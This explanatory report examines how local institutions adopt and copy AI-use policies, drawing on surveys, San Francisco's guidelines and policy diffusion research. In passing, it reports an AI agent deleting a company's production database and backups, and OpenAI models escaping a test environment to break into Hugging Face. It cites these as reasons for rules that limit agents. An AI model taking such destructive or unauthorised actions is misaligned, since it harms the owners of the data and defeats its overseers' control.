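# How AI safety rules spread among local institutions: learning, copying, competition and compulsion

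## Which local bodies write rules for AI, and what do the rules say?

A local AI policy sets out how a city, school district, hospital, court or police department allows its own people to use artificial intelligence. Most of these policies concern generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot that produce text, images or code on request. Seattle was among the first American cities to adopt a policy, in 2023, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI* (Liu, 2026) reviews 24 public documents from major cities, nearly all of which deal with the city's own use of AI. The exception Liu singles out is a New York City law aimed at employers and employment agencies.

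No single regulator writes these rules for everyone, so each body drafts its own or borrows them from elsewhere. Thousands of small bodies handle people's records, school places and medical care, so it matters a good deal to those people where the bodies get their rules and whether the rules get better or worse as they spread.

### The bodies and their size

The Census Bureau counted 91,438 local governments in the United States in 2025. *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026) divides them into 19,489 municipalities, 16,184 townships, 3,031 counties, 12,535 independent school districts and 40,199 special districts, which provide particular services such as water, libraries or fire protection. Another 1,318 school systems belong to a larger government. Police departments usually belong to a city or county, and the National Policing Institute puts the number of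 state and local police agencies at nearly 18,000 as of 2018. There are about 4,400 general hospitals outside the federal system, an estimate based on a 2024 survey that 2,253 of them answered, a response rate of 51%.

Most of these bodies are small. Pennsylvania has 2,555 municipalities, and nearly 90% of them have fewer than 10,000 residents. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) describes places where a handful of employees handle everything from procurement to payroll. An office that small is unlikely to include anyone whose job is to think about AI, and it may not have a lawyer. Of the country's police agencies, 93% have fewer than 100 sworn officers. Thomson Reuters' *U.S State Courts are cautious about GenAI* (2025) reports a 2025 survey of state courts in which 68% said they had staff shortages. Even hospitals, which have compliance departments,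 spend little on governing AI. Advisory Board (2025) cites a Black Book Research survey in which the median small hospital set aside 2.3% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget for this, compared with 6.8% at large health systems.

### San Francisco's guidelines, clause by clause

San Francisco gave 30,000 city employees access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat in the summer of 2025 and updated its AI guidelines at about the same time. The guidelines are a fair example of what a local policy contains.

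Local rules make staff responsible for anything they make with AI and then use or share, and require them to review the output thoroughly first. Both duties matter because language models state false things fluently (hallucination), and a resident who trusts the city's official messages may not notice an invented fact. *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a post on Coates' Canons, a University of North Carolina blog for local governments, also recommends that staff check facts before any output goes into a decision or a message, and that they remain responsible whether or not AI was involved. Some cities also prohibit certain decisions made without human review. Nashville, for example, bars fully automated decisions that may substantially affect residents and that involve no meaningful human oversight.

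Next, the city limits staff to secure tools. In practice, a rule like this means employees have to go through the IT department. Chapel Hill, North Carolina, requires staff to obtain every AI service, including free ones, through the town's ordinary technology procedures and to get approval before opening an account. Such rules respond to how employees already use AI. Coates' Canons cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work, 70% of those used free public tools, and 48% of employees had uploaded sensitive company information to public tools. Approval matters more now that some products are agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. In April 2026, one such agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in under nine seconds.

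The same worry leads to limits on confidential data. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026), an order dated 11 June, warns officers that models learn from what users type and may repeat it to others, so anything an officer enters becomes in effect public. This is cautious, since whether a service learns from its users depends on the service and the contract. San Francisco's restrictions vary from one approved tool to another. Health records are the usual hard case, because a tool that is safe enough for a press release may not meet federal security requirements for patient data.

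San Francisco also requires staff to disclose AI use in public-facing or sensitive work. Drafters probably find this clause the hardest to get right. Coates' Canons raises the question of whether staff must disclose AI use when they take an idea from a chatbot but write the memo alone, or when a text has gone through a dozen rounds of prompting. It also notes that local governments don't generally ask staff to label work done with other software. San José takes a different approach to openness by keeping a public inventory of the AI systems it runs, so residents can look up a tool even if a letter written with it isn't labeled.

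Some local rules ban certain uses of AI outright. Only 7 of the 24 documents that Liu examined name prohibited uses, and these vary widely. San Francisco forbids deepfakes, meaning fake images, audio or video that people could mistake for real. Long Beach bans specific products, including DeepSeek and Otter.ai. San José prohibits emotion analysis, social scoring and the manipulation of people's behaviour. Seattle's 2025 update also bars emotion analysis and social scoring, and the European Union's AI Act prohibits some forms of both. The two cities could have chosen these bans separately, but it looks more like the wording spread from one place to another.

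San Francisco's five guidelines address employees, not vendors. Seattle's whole policy also applies to vendors, contractors and consultants who provide city services. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by the professional association for school technology leaders, found that 56% of school districts require vendors to supply information about the safety of their products. Vendor clauses matter most in hospitals, where rules about what staff type into a chatbot hardly affect the predictive AI that vendors supply. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found that 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic records.

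### Norms and written rules

These clauses count as safety norms because each aims to prevent a specific harm, such as a false statement in a benefits letter, a child's disciplinary record stored in a chatbot's logs, or a permit refused by software that nobody checked. This is closer to workplace safety than to the tests a laboratory runs on a new model, but the two have started to overlap. Coates' Canons argues that towns should set limits on agents partly because OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

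A written rule is a text issued by somebody with authority, while a norm is an expectation about behaviour that members of a group share and hold one another to. Either can exist without the other. Gallup polled 2,069 American public-school teachers in February and March 2026 about ten tasks for which they might use AI; about 48% received only informal guidance from administrators and 34% received none. A school where everyone knows not to paste in student names has a norm, even if its handbook has no such rule. In a survey of about 2,000 state and local government employees, described by Gerald Young of MissionSquare Research Institute in ICMA's *AI in Local Government*, between 15 and 20% did not know whether their organisation regulated or prohibited AI. Any such rule had not become a norm for them. Counts of adopted rules therefore don't show whether the rules change what staff do.

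### How many bodies have a policy

Japan has the best figures, because the national government surveys every local body and, in the latest round, all 1,788 replied, including the 47 prefectures, which are the regional tier. According to *自治体における生成AI導入状況* (2026), a report on generative AI in local government by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 853 bodies (48%) had guidelines on 31 October 2025, up from 359 at the end of 2023 and 647 at the end of 2024. Another 198 were drafting them, and 737 had neither guidelines nor a draft. Guidelines were more common among bodies that had introduced generative AI (81%) than among those still piloting it (38%).

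American figures are patchier and depend heavily on how they are collected, most clearly for school districts. Of the 607 districts that answered a CoSN survey in early 2026, 79% had some guidelines for generative AI, up from 57% a year before. George Mason University's *AI Governance in Virginia's Public Schools* (2026) instead examined what 50 of Virginia's 131 school divisions had posted by June 2026. It found an AI policy in 19 of them (38%), a policy under development in 2, and nothing identifiable in the other 29. The 50 included the state's 15 largest divisions, which if anything should push the figure up.

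Part of the gap between 79% and 38% comes from differing definitions. CoSN's survey counts a paragraph added to an acceptable-use policy as a guideline, but a search for an AI policy could easily miss it, along with any memo that a district never posted. CoSN asked separately about new policies written specifically for AI, and that share was also 38%, double the year before. The match may be a coincidence, since one figure is national and the other comes from a single state. Self-selection probably explains some of the rest of the gap, because technology leaders with a policy to report have more reason to respond. CoSN's reported 4% margin of error covers only chance. In Washington, DC, *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026), from the city's education agency, OSSE, reports that 45% of school bodies have written guidance for staff and 34% have it for students.

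EdSurge's *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* sorts published school policies into five levels by what they allow. The largest group, 44.3%, is at the middle level, which lets students use AI when the teacher permits it.

Surveys find fewer hospitals with AI governance when they apply a stricter test. ONC found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, from 59% of small hospitals to 96% of large ones. Among the users, 66% had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating it, and 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy. In Black Book's late 2025 survey of 182 hospital leaders, reported by HIT Consultant, 29% had adopted and enforced policies on matters such as model inventories and sign-offs, while 48% were still drafting them. The Healthcare Financial Management Association and a research firm surveyed 233 health systems in the second quarter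 of 2025. Of these, 88% used AI and 17% had a mature governance structure, according to *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* in Becker's Hospital Review. More than a third of those investing in AI had no formal data policy for it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*.

There is little data on how many municipalities have AI rules. Tyler Technologies' *AI at the Local Level* reports that 33% had a defined policy or framework, 30% were developing one, 19% relied on informal practice and 15% had no guidance. But only 54 municipal officials took part, and the company sells software to governments.

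Police figures have a similar weakness. PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* (2026) reports that half of the public safety agencies using AI have no formal policy. PowerDMS sells policy-management software, and it surveyed 1,975 individuals across policing, corrections, emergency dispatch and fire services, so the figure depends on what employees know about their employers' policies. AI use is common among agencies that pay attention to the subject. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) found that 83% of the agencies at its April roundtable had formally deployed an AI tool. Forces can also share a policy, as Surrey and Sussex do in England with Surrey Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

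Court rules on AI are hard to count this way because one order from a state's highest court can cover every courtroom beneath it. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) tracks court orders, formal rules and policies on AI on a national map, according to its *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. Use was still low in 2025, when 17% of court professionals told Thomson Reuters that their court used generative AI. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) describes state courts as having moved from deciding whether to adopt AI to the harder work of adopting it.

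### What small governments asked for

National surveys mostly miss the townships and boroughs that make up most of American government. Pitt Cyber, a policy institute at the University of Pittsburgh, tried to reach them in 2026 together with the Local Government Academy, a Pennsylvania non-profit that trains local officials. Thirty-five people replied, mostly senior staff in places of 5,000 to 20,000 residents.

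Two thirds of them used generative AI for work at least monthly. More than half worked somewhere that had rolled out an enterprise tool such as Copilot, yet more than a quarter also used free personal accounts for work. Most had no policy on generative AI, and more than half of those without one thought one would be useful. Around two fifths, the largest group, called their leadership's position neutral or unclear. Half named lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use, ahead of budgets at 38%.

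Silva and colleagues also asked what help would be most useful. Respondents wanted to see how nearby governments were using AI, and they wanted basic training. A formal report or written guidance ranked well below live exchange with peers.

The sample is small, self-selected and from one state, as Silva and colleagues point out. People who answer a survey sent out with a training organisation's help may also be unusually keen on training and meetings. By contrast, when OSSE asked Washington's school bodies to rank possible forms of help, they put model policies for teaching first, model policies on data privacy second and meetings to share practice sixth of seven. Perhaps schools feel a greater need for a written policy because they deal with parents and student records every day. Or perhaps people ask for documents from a state-level agency and for conversation from a training body. Two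 small surveys can't settle the question, but the difference matters because people can talk about things that went wrong, which a finished document often leaves out.

### The vocabulary of policy diffusion

Political scientists call the wider process policy diffusion, in which one government's or institution's choice of a policy changes the chance that others will choose it. They usually distinguish four mechanisms. Learning means adopting, changing or rejecting a policy because of its known results elsewhere. Emulation means copying a policy to resemble the body that has it, whatever the results. Competition means choosing a policy because of how it could affect the movement of residents, firms or money between places. Coercion means adopting or dropping a policy because a higher authority or a funder requires it or attaches a penalty.

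The *Mayors AI Playbook* (2026), which the U.S. Conference of Mayors produced with Google, invites cities to look to their peers and offers Boston's guidelines as an example. If a mayor adopted them because Boston's staff leaked less data afterwards, she would be learning, whereas if she wanted her city to be more like Boston, she would be emulating. She might also hope to attract technology firms, or need a policy on file to qualify for a state grant. The text on her city's website would be identical in all four cases, so researchers need indirect tests to tell the mechanisms apart.

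AI rules often spread as templates, which are ready-made policy texts that others can adopt. San José launched the GovAI Coalition, a group of government agencies that supplies policy templates to any agency that wants them. In Japan, the national government supplies one. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「自治体における AI 活用・導入ガイドブック＜導入手順編＞（第４版）」の公表について* (2025), a notice sent to every prefecture and municipality on 16 December 2025, announced a revised guidebook with a template for local generative AI guidelines attached. The notice is technical advice, so no town has to use the template.

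A set of local rules is robust if it still protects people when one body, template or supplier fails. The spread of rules is error-correcting if somebody notices faults, traces them to their source and repairs them in the places that adopted them. One is possible without the other. If every township wrote its own policy, a bad clause would hurt only one township, but the others wouldn't hear of it and could make the same mistake. A shared template would spread a bad clause to all of them, but a single correction could in principle reach them all, provided the supplier knew who had adopted the text and the adopters still followed its updates.

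## How can learning be told apart from copying?

Whether AI rules improve as they spread depends a good deal on why each place adopts them. A town that adopts a disclosure clause because it worked elsewhere has a reason to notice if it stops working, while a town that adopts it because a larger city did has much less reason to check. Distinguishing these motives requires indirect tests.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) was the first large statistical study, across many states, of how policies spread from city to city. It covered smoking policies, but its method and weaknesses are a natural starting point for studying AI rules.

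### Four reasons to do what the neighbours did

In learning, officials focus on the action, which is the policy itself. They look at whether it worked, how it got through the council and whether anyone lost an election over it. In emulation, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, officials focus on the actor, the government that has the policy, and want to resemble it. In Shipan and Volden's examples, someone who sees another person burned by a hot stove and keeps their own hand away has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did, without considering the danger, is emulating.

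Learning and copying should produce different patterns of spread. A good result is informative wherever it happens, so learning can cross long distances and run from small places to large ones. Its influence should also fade slowly, because results take months or years to appear and stay relevant afterwards. Copying should run quickly from large, wealthy, admired places to smaller ones. A city that only wants to look like the leader has no reason to wait for results, and if it hasn't followed within a year or two, it has probably moved on.

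Competition can discourage or encourage adoption. A restaurant smoking ban may send diners to the next town, so each city has a reason to wait until its neighbours act. When cities benefit from having the same policy, as with connecting infrastructure, a neighbour's adoption makes adoption more attractive. Either effect should be local and last as long as the neighbours' policies do.

Coercion comes from a higher government or a funder. American cities have no sovereignty under the Constitution, so a state can forbid them to act. A funder can attach conditions to its money, as the federal government did when it used highway funds to get states to raise the drinking age. We would expect coercion to produce an abrupt change in every city under the same government. In *Transnational diffusion*, a review of research on how policies spread between countries, Gilardi (2012) doubts that coercion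 is strictly a form of diffusion, since the governments being coerced aren't influencing one another, but he covers it because much of the literature does.

Suppose AI policies appear first in one big city, then in its suburbs, then across the state. The suburbs may have watched the city's results, admired the city, or waited until the city's move made it safe to act. Or the state may have made a written policy a condition of a grant, and the city submitted its policy first because it had more staff. In each case, places adopt policies after their neighbours do, and for a long time many studies tested only for that pattern.

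### Smoking rules in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden tracked three types of antismoking rule from 1975 to 2000 in the 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 residents in 2000. The rules limited smoking in government buildings, limited smoking in restaurants, or aimed to keep cigarettes from minors. The data have one row for each city, year and type of rule. The outcome is 1 in the year when the city passes its first rule of that type and 0 in the years before. After that, the city has no more rows for that type. Only about 1.5% of rows are adoptions.

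The model is a logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of adoption as a sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the city adopts in that year, each x is a measured fact about the city or its surroundings, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. If one x rises by d and nothing else changes, the odds of adoption are multiplied by exp(b × d).

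The hard part is finding a measure for each mechanism. For learning, Shipan and Volden used the share of the state's population that lived in cities with the rule at the start of the year. For competition, they divided the total population of cities within ten miles that lacked the rule by the city's own population. A town beside a city five times its size scores 5 and the city scores 0.2, because the town has far more business to lose. For emulation, they recorded whether the nearest larger city in the state already had the rule. For coercion, they used two measures, one for a state rule on the same subject and one for a state law that preempts local rules.

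When the other three mechanisms are left out, the coefficient on learning is 3.98. Learning is measured as a share of population from 0 to 1, so an increase of ten percentage points multiplies the odds of adoption by exp(3.98 × 0.1) = 1.49, a rise of 49%. For a city with the average yearly chance of adoption, 1.5%, that raises the chance to about 2.2%. Preemption has a coefficient of −2.80, which multiplies the odds by exp(−2.80) = 0.06, a fall of 94%, and lowers the same city's chance to about one in a thousand.

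The table gives these multipliers for every mechanism, calculated from the published coefficients. The first column of results comes from models with one mechanism each, the second from a model with all of them, and the third from a model with all of them measured two years earlier. Every model also controls for factors such as the city's size, income and education, the state's smoking rate and tobacco industry, and the year.

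| Mechanism | Change in the stand-in variable | Alone | Together | Together, two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 points more of the state's population covered | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| Competition | One standard deviation more people nearby without the rule | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Emulation | Nearest larger city has the rule | about 3 | 1.58 | 1.28 |
| Coercion | State has a rule of its own | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
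| Coercion | State preempts local rules | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The estimate for emulation changes most when the mechanisms are modelled together. When emulation is modelled alone, a city is three times as likely to act if its larger neighbour has acted. Adding the other mechanisms cuts the coefficient by more than half, to 0.456, and most of the fall comes from the learning variable. Much of what looked like copying the larger neighbour was therefore a response to adoption across the whole state, and a study that measured only the neighbour effect would have greatly overestimated copying. The coercion estimates hardly change, which suggests that pressure from the state is a separate process.

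The two-year lag tests the idea that emulation is short-lived. The emulation coefficient again drops by nearly half, to 0.243, while learning and competition each lose less than a quarter. This fits the prediction, but I would not rely heavily on it, because the standard errors on the two emulation estimates are 0.155 and 0.175, so the drop between them is no bigger than the uncertainty.

Shipan and Volden also conclude that smaller governments learn less and copy more, which they attribute to larger cities having bigger and more professional staffs. For each extra percentage point of the state's population covered, the odds of adoption rise by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000. A larger neighbour's adoption raises the odds by 59% in the smaller city and by 34% in the larger, and this effect disappears at about 1.2 million people. The effect of fear of losing business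 disappears at a much smaller size, around 147,000. Preemption and state rules bind large and small cities about equally.

This is the most worrying of their results for AI rules, and it probably understates the problem. The smallest cities in the data had 50,000 people, more than five times as many as most Pennsylvania municipalities have. If copying keeps increasing as places get smaller, the typical American local government is even more prone to it than the smallest cities studied, but the study can't show this because it left such places out.

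### What "opportunity to learn" leaves out

The learning variable measures how much there was to learn from, not whether officials learned. Shipan and Volden acknowledge this and call it the "opportunity to learn". Officials can't learn from a policy that nobody has tried, and they can learn more when many places have tried it on many people. Shipan and Volden had no city-by-city record of how well each smoking rule worked.

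They defend using adoption as a measure of success because smoking rules turned out to be clear successes. Cities rarely repealed them, and public health studies found that such measures could cut smoking without necessarily reducing restaurant or hotel revenue. If a policy works nearly everywhere, a city that responds to its adoption elsewhere is responding, roughly, to its success. They add that without such evidence it would be harder to say what cities were learning from one another.

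Learning is harder to tell apart from copying for most local AI rules. No body of studies shows that cities with a human-review clause send out fewer false letters than cities without one, and few of the rules are old enough for the absence of repeals to be good evidence that they work. A place considering a rule can see from the number of adopters that the rule is common, but not that it works.

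Suppose a council thinks a disclosure clause is equally likely to make staff check their work or to do nothing. A nearby city that has adopted the clause then audits its letters and reports fewer errors. If such a report is four times as likely when the clause works as when it doesn't, the council should move from even odds to four to one, or 80%. If the council instead hears only that the city adopted the clause, and the city would have done so whether or not it worked, the council should stay at 50%, because the news is equally likely either way. Ten more such adoptions shouldn't change that. If the council takes them as proof, it has joined an information cascade, in which adopters follow earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves.

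Earlier adoptions carry information if the earlier adopters had some of their own, perhaps from a careful pilot in Boston or San José. But the statistical model can't detect whether anyone ran such a pilot, so it would give the same coefficient for a chain of well-informed cities as for a chain of cities copying one another.

### The identification problem

Gilardi divides this problem into two parts. Researchers first have to show that policies cluster in space and time because governments influence one another, rather than because the same shock hit them all. They then have to identify the kind of influence.

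In 1889 Francis Galton objected that some of the cases in a comparison of marriage customs among different peoples might be "duplicate copies of the same original" and so not independent evidence. He feared that influence would be mistaken for independent invention. With AI rules, independent responses to the same event can also be mistaken for influence. ChatGPT reached every city, school and court in the country in the same few weeks of late 2022, so one would expect a wave of policies in the following two years even if officials in different places had never spoken to each other.

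The usual statistical remedy is to include a weighted average of other governments' policies in the model, along with controls for each government's own circumstances and for the year. The weights define which places count as near, such as those that share a border or compete in the same export markets. Controls for the year absorb shocks that affect every place equally, but not those that affect some places more, such as a software supplier switching on an AI feature for all its hospital customers in a region.

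Gilardi thinks the literature has succeeded on the first problem, since study after study finds influence between governments after such controls. It has made less progress on the second, because researchers have used nearly the same measure to represent different mechanisms: the share of other governments that already have a policy, or the average of their policies. Studies of pension privatisation used it for learning. Studies of how norms spread used it for emulation, reasoning that a norm gains force as more countries accept it. A study of capital taxes used the average rate elsewhere for competition. Shipan and Volden's learning variable is a measure of this kind. Part of what they call learning could be a growing sense among city managers that a respectable city restricts smoking, and such a norm would also strengthen as coverage rose and would also persist. Their separate measure of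 emulation covers only imitation of the nearest larger city.

A better test is whether a policy spreads faster from places where it went well, as it should if officials learn. Gilardi describes a study by Craig Volden of the Children's Health Insurance Program, which American states run with federal money. Volden paired each state with every other and checked whether the first moved closer to the second's policy. It was more likely to do so if the second had reduced the share of poor children without insurance. A study of investment treaties between countries similarly found that governments were more likely to sign when other countries' experience linked the treaties to more foreign investment. Neither test requires the policy to have caused the results, because both concern what officials believed.

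Even with these tests, learning is not a clear-cut category. Officials may learn about the wrong thing, such as whether a reform lost its sponsors votes, and they may generalise from one vivid case. After Chile privatised its pensions in 1981, savings rose. Other Latin American governments took this as proof that privatisation worked and did the same, though the rise turned out to have mainly other causes. Still, better evidence can correct a government that misread the evidence, and is less likely to correct one that never looked at any.

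What officials talk about can also help distinguish learning from copying. Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest (2018), in *Policy Diffusion*, used a computer to sort 52,000 newspaper paragraphs about smoking restrictions, from 49 American states between 1996 and 2013, into topics. Some topics concerned checkable consequences, such as what bans do to bars and casinos, while others concerned values, mainly freedom and health. If states were learning, earlier adoptions by the states they usually follow should have changed how often the checkable topics came up, and they did. If states were copying, talk about values should have faded as the policy came to be taken for granted, but Gilardi and colleagues found no such link. This evidence covers only state debates as newspapers reported them. A town council's discussion of its AI policy may get no press, but the same sorting could be done on council minutes.

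Gilardi argued in 2012 that nobody had conclusively shown competition, learning or emulation at work, and that fitting slightly better models to the same kind of data wouldn't help much. He wanted new sources of data, including texts.

### Measuring shared wording

The simplest way to compare the wording of AI policies is to count the phrases they share. If two policies have the same ten words in a row, coincidence is unlikely, but this method misses copying if someone has changed every ninth word.

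Alignment methods can match passages despite small differences in wording. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) applied one to about 500,000 bills from American state legislatures, using an algorithm that biologists devised to match genetic sequences. The algorithm adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for each mismatch and each gap, and looks for the stretch with the highest total. In one example, an Alaska bill and a North Carolina bill both propose a "compact for a balanced budget", an exact five-word match. The longer stretch around that phrase has thirteen matching words, two mismatches (one bill has "sections" where the other has "article", and the article numbers differ) and one gap, where North Carolina has an extra "a". If a match earns two points and a mismatch or gap loses one, the short phrase scores 10 and the long stretch scores 26 − 3 = 23,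 so the algorithm picks the long one.

The example also shows the main problem, which is boilerplate. Much of the extra matching text is the standard wording for amending a statute, which every legislature uses and which has nothing to do with budgets. AI policies have their own boilerplate, such as references to student privacy law, and a careless comparison will count it as borrowing. Linder and colleagues checked their scores against outside evidence. The scores were higher for bills that a national legislative association had classed as the same policy, and for pairs of states that earlier research had linked.

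Other methods turn each text into a list of numbers and measure the angle between the lists, using a score called cosine similarity. For simple word counts, the score runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for identical proportions of words. It can be high even when two rules differ in a word that matters. "Staff may use AI" and "staff may not use AI" share four words and have a similarity of 4 / (√4 × √5) = 0.89, although they have opposite meanings.

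Shared wording does not prove that one body influenced another. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014), which looked for recycled passages in scientific articles, describes cases where one author seemed to have taken text from another but both had taken it from a third. For AI rules, the third source will often be a template, so two school districts with the same paragraph may never have heard of each other. Shared wording also doesn't show who used it first, so researchers need dates. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that 72% of the guidance documents issued by 35 state education departments and Puerto Rico had no version history.

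Similarity can also arise without a common source text. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared governments' public lists of their AI systems, scoring each pair of lists by the proportion of their combined fields that both share. If the lists were converging, those launched within two years of each other should be more alike. Such pairs scored 0.540 on average, against 0.504 for the rest. When Das and Guha randomly shuffled the launch dates many times, 18% of the shuffles produced a gap at least that large, so it could easily be chance. They caution that even clear similarity wouldn't establish borrowing, because governments face the same administrative problems and have a limited vocabulary for describing AI.

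Officials can ask a chatbot to draft AI rules, a complication that did not arise with smoking rules. Two towns that give the same model the same request may get closely matching policies without any contact between them. A town can also paste in a neighbour's policy and ask for a rewrite, copying all of its substance but almost none of its wording. The possibility is real, since 11 of the 36 documents that Memon and colleagues examined disclosed some use of AI in their preparation. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) describes a classifier trained on 4,721 pairs of legislative passages that people had labelled by how closely they were related. It can link bills that look different on the surface, so it would help detect rewrites, but it would not show whether two similar policies came from copying or from separate requests to the same model.

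Proof that a place copied a law's wording does not establish why it adopted the policy. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2018) treats the spread of a law as two decisions, first whether to have the policy and then how much of someone else's wording to use. In nearly 400 bills on 12 subjects, less professional state legislatures copied more of the text. The most likely reason was a lack of money for staff, though the evidence for this was not conclusive. A small town might therefore choose a rule for good reasons but copy the wording because it has no lawyer, while another might write its own text for a policy it wanted only because a bigger city had one.

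Copied mistakes are more telling, because they show where a text came from and that the people who copied it did not read it closely. Gilardi repeats a case in which Venezuela copied Mexico's list of tax havens, kept the references to the Mexican constitution and, since Mexico had listed Venezuela, blacklisted itself. In Missouri, the governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from a lobby group's model bill.

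### Following citations

A citation shows a direction that matching text does not, because an institution must know of a document to cite it. Memon and colleagues distinguished two kinds of citation. In an explicit adoption, a state says that it has taken something specific, as when Wisconsin presents material as "borrowed from" Washington. In a reference, a state only lists another state's document in a footnote or on a page of resources. The distinction matters because only 8 of the 61 citations they found between states were adoptions.

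A citation is still weak evidence of motive. Officials may cite a leading state because its guidance worked, because its name adds authority, or because its document was the first they found in a search. Guidance published earlier also collects more citations because it has been available longer. Citation counts leave out uncredited copying, so Memon and colleagues also compared wording, but they leave the question of which mechanism was at work to future research. Das and Guha call for evidence of who lent whom a template, who gave technical help, which professional networks the drafters belonged to, and why the drafters made their choices.

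### What would count as learning about AI rules

Learning can be told apart from copying only if someone has measured a rule's effects, for example by counting the letters sent out with invented facts, or the confidential files staff put into public chatbots, before and after the rule came in. The test is then whether other places respond differently to good and bad results. If a clause spreads just as fast from cities where it failed as from cities where it worked, officials aren't learning from its effects, even if many of them cite it.

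Refusals and changes are better evidence of learning than adoptions. Suppose a city found that its staff ignored a broad duty to disclose AI use, but that a narrow duty covering public letters worked. If later adopters of its policy narrowed that clause and kept the rest of the text, that change would be stronger evidence of learning than all the matching paragraphs. Researchers who compare texts mostly look for what stayed the same, but to detect learning they should look at what changed and whether it changed in the direction the evidence supports.

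Timing can rule out learning from a policy's effects. A council that adopts a neighbour's policy three weeks after the neighbour passed it can't be responding to its effects, because it hasn't had any yet. At most, the council has learned that the policy can pass without trouble, which doesn't show whether it makes residents safer.

Whose rules an institution follows can also help distinguish learning from copying, to some extent. Institutions tend to admire larger or more prestigious ones, so it is hard to explain as emulation a large city's decision to rewrite its rule after a township's bad experience. Institutions that are learning should also give extra weight to unlikely successes. Swiss advocates of smoking bans emphasized that Italy, which had a poor reputation for enforcing rules, had introduced one without difficulty. By the same logic, a review requirement that a four-person office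 can sustain should interest other small towns more than one that works in San Francisco.

Most of the evidence that separates learning from copying is in documents other than the policy, such as the staff memo to the council, the minutes, and emails to the neighbouring town's clerk. Records made before the vote are better evidence than later interviews, because few officials will say a year afterwards that they adopted a policy because a bigger city had it.

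## How much of the wording of local AI rules is copied?

Most research starts with the AI policies themselves, because they are much easier to obtain than the staff memos and emails behind them. The fullest comparison, a November 2026 study by Memon and colleagues at the University of Washington, covers 36 state guidance documents for schools, totaling 1,539 pages. School districts are the guidance's main readers, though it doesn't bind them. Nearly all the documents (97%) address school administrators directly, and some states add a template that a district can adopt as its own policy.

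### Word-for-word copying

The clearest copying is from TeachAI, an initiative that the non-profit Code.org helped launch and that publishes a toolkit on AI guidance for schools. Of the 36 documents, 28 (78%) cite it. Wyoming's guidance copies the toolkit's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted the same text.

Memon and colleagues found 6,239 runs of ten words shared between documents. They also found 88 pairs of sentences with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, meaning they are identical or nearly identical.

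The first figure makes the copying look more extensive than it is because it counts overlapping ten-word runs. A copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, so 69 such passages, or about 6,900 words, would produce the whole total. Even at 300 words a page, the 36 documents come to more than 460,000 words, so verbatim copying probably makes up 1 or 2% of the text. That average is a poor guide to any one state, though. Illinois's guidance runs to 408 pages, more than a quarter of the total. Wyoming's has nine, and a Wyoming district that turns to its state for help gets TeachAI's text.

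American lawmakers routinely copy legislation with small changes. State AI bills often reuse language from other bills or model bills, as the ACLU (2026) notes, and the small changes are sometimes significant.

### A shared core and a long tail

The 36 documents contain 5,351 references to 328 distinct sources. Five sources each appear in at least half of the documents. Two are federal privacy laws: FERPA (29 documents), which protects student records, and COPPA (27), which limits what online services may collect from young children. The others are TeachAI, the U.S. Department of Education (28) and ISTE (20), a professional association for educators.

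A state that cites FERPA hasn't necessarily copied anyone, since its schools have to obey the law and any competent drafter would mention it. Existing law probably also explains much of the agreement on topics such as data privacy, which 97% of the documents cover. Agreement is much weaker on subjects that arrived with generative AI and had no existing body of school law. Half of the documents discuss deepfakes and 22% discuss AI companions. States issued or updated most of these documents in 2026.

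Outside this core, states mostly used different material. Two thirds of the sources (219 of 328) appear in only one state's document, and no framework written specifically for AI appears in more than eight. For an average pair of states, 13% of the sources cited by either were cited by both. At that rate, two states that each cited 19 sources, the median, would share about four. Most of the overlap comes from FERPA, COPPA, TeachAI and the Department of Education, which together account for 2.4 shared sources in an average pair.

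Documents from states in the same region were no more alike than documents from states in different regions. Most of what the documents share comes from the federal government and a few national organisations, so a study that looked only for influence between neighbours would have missed it.

Counting sources can exaggerate how independently a state worked, since a drafter can list 20 organisations in a bibliography and take the rules from one of them. Contributor credits offer a partial check. Memon and colleagues found 22 documents that credit people or groups. Of the 491 credited people with a listed employer, 71% worked for schools, districts or state education departments. All but one of the 22 documents cite a non-profit, but only seven name one as a contributor. So school officials did most of the drafting, and outside organisations influenced it mainly through what they had already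 published.

### States that cite other states

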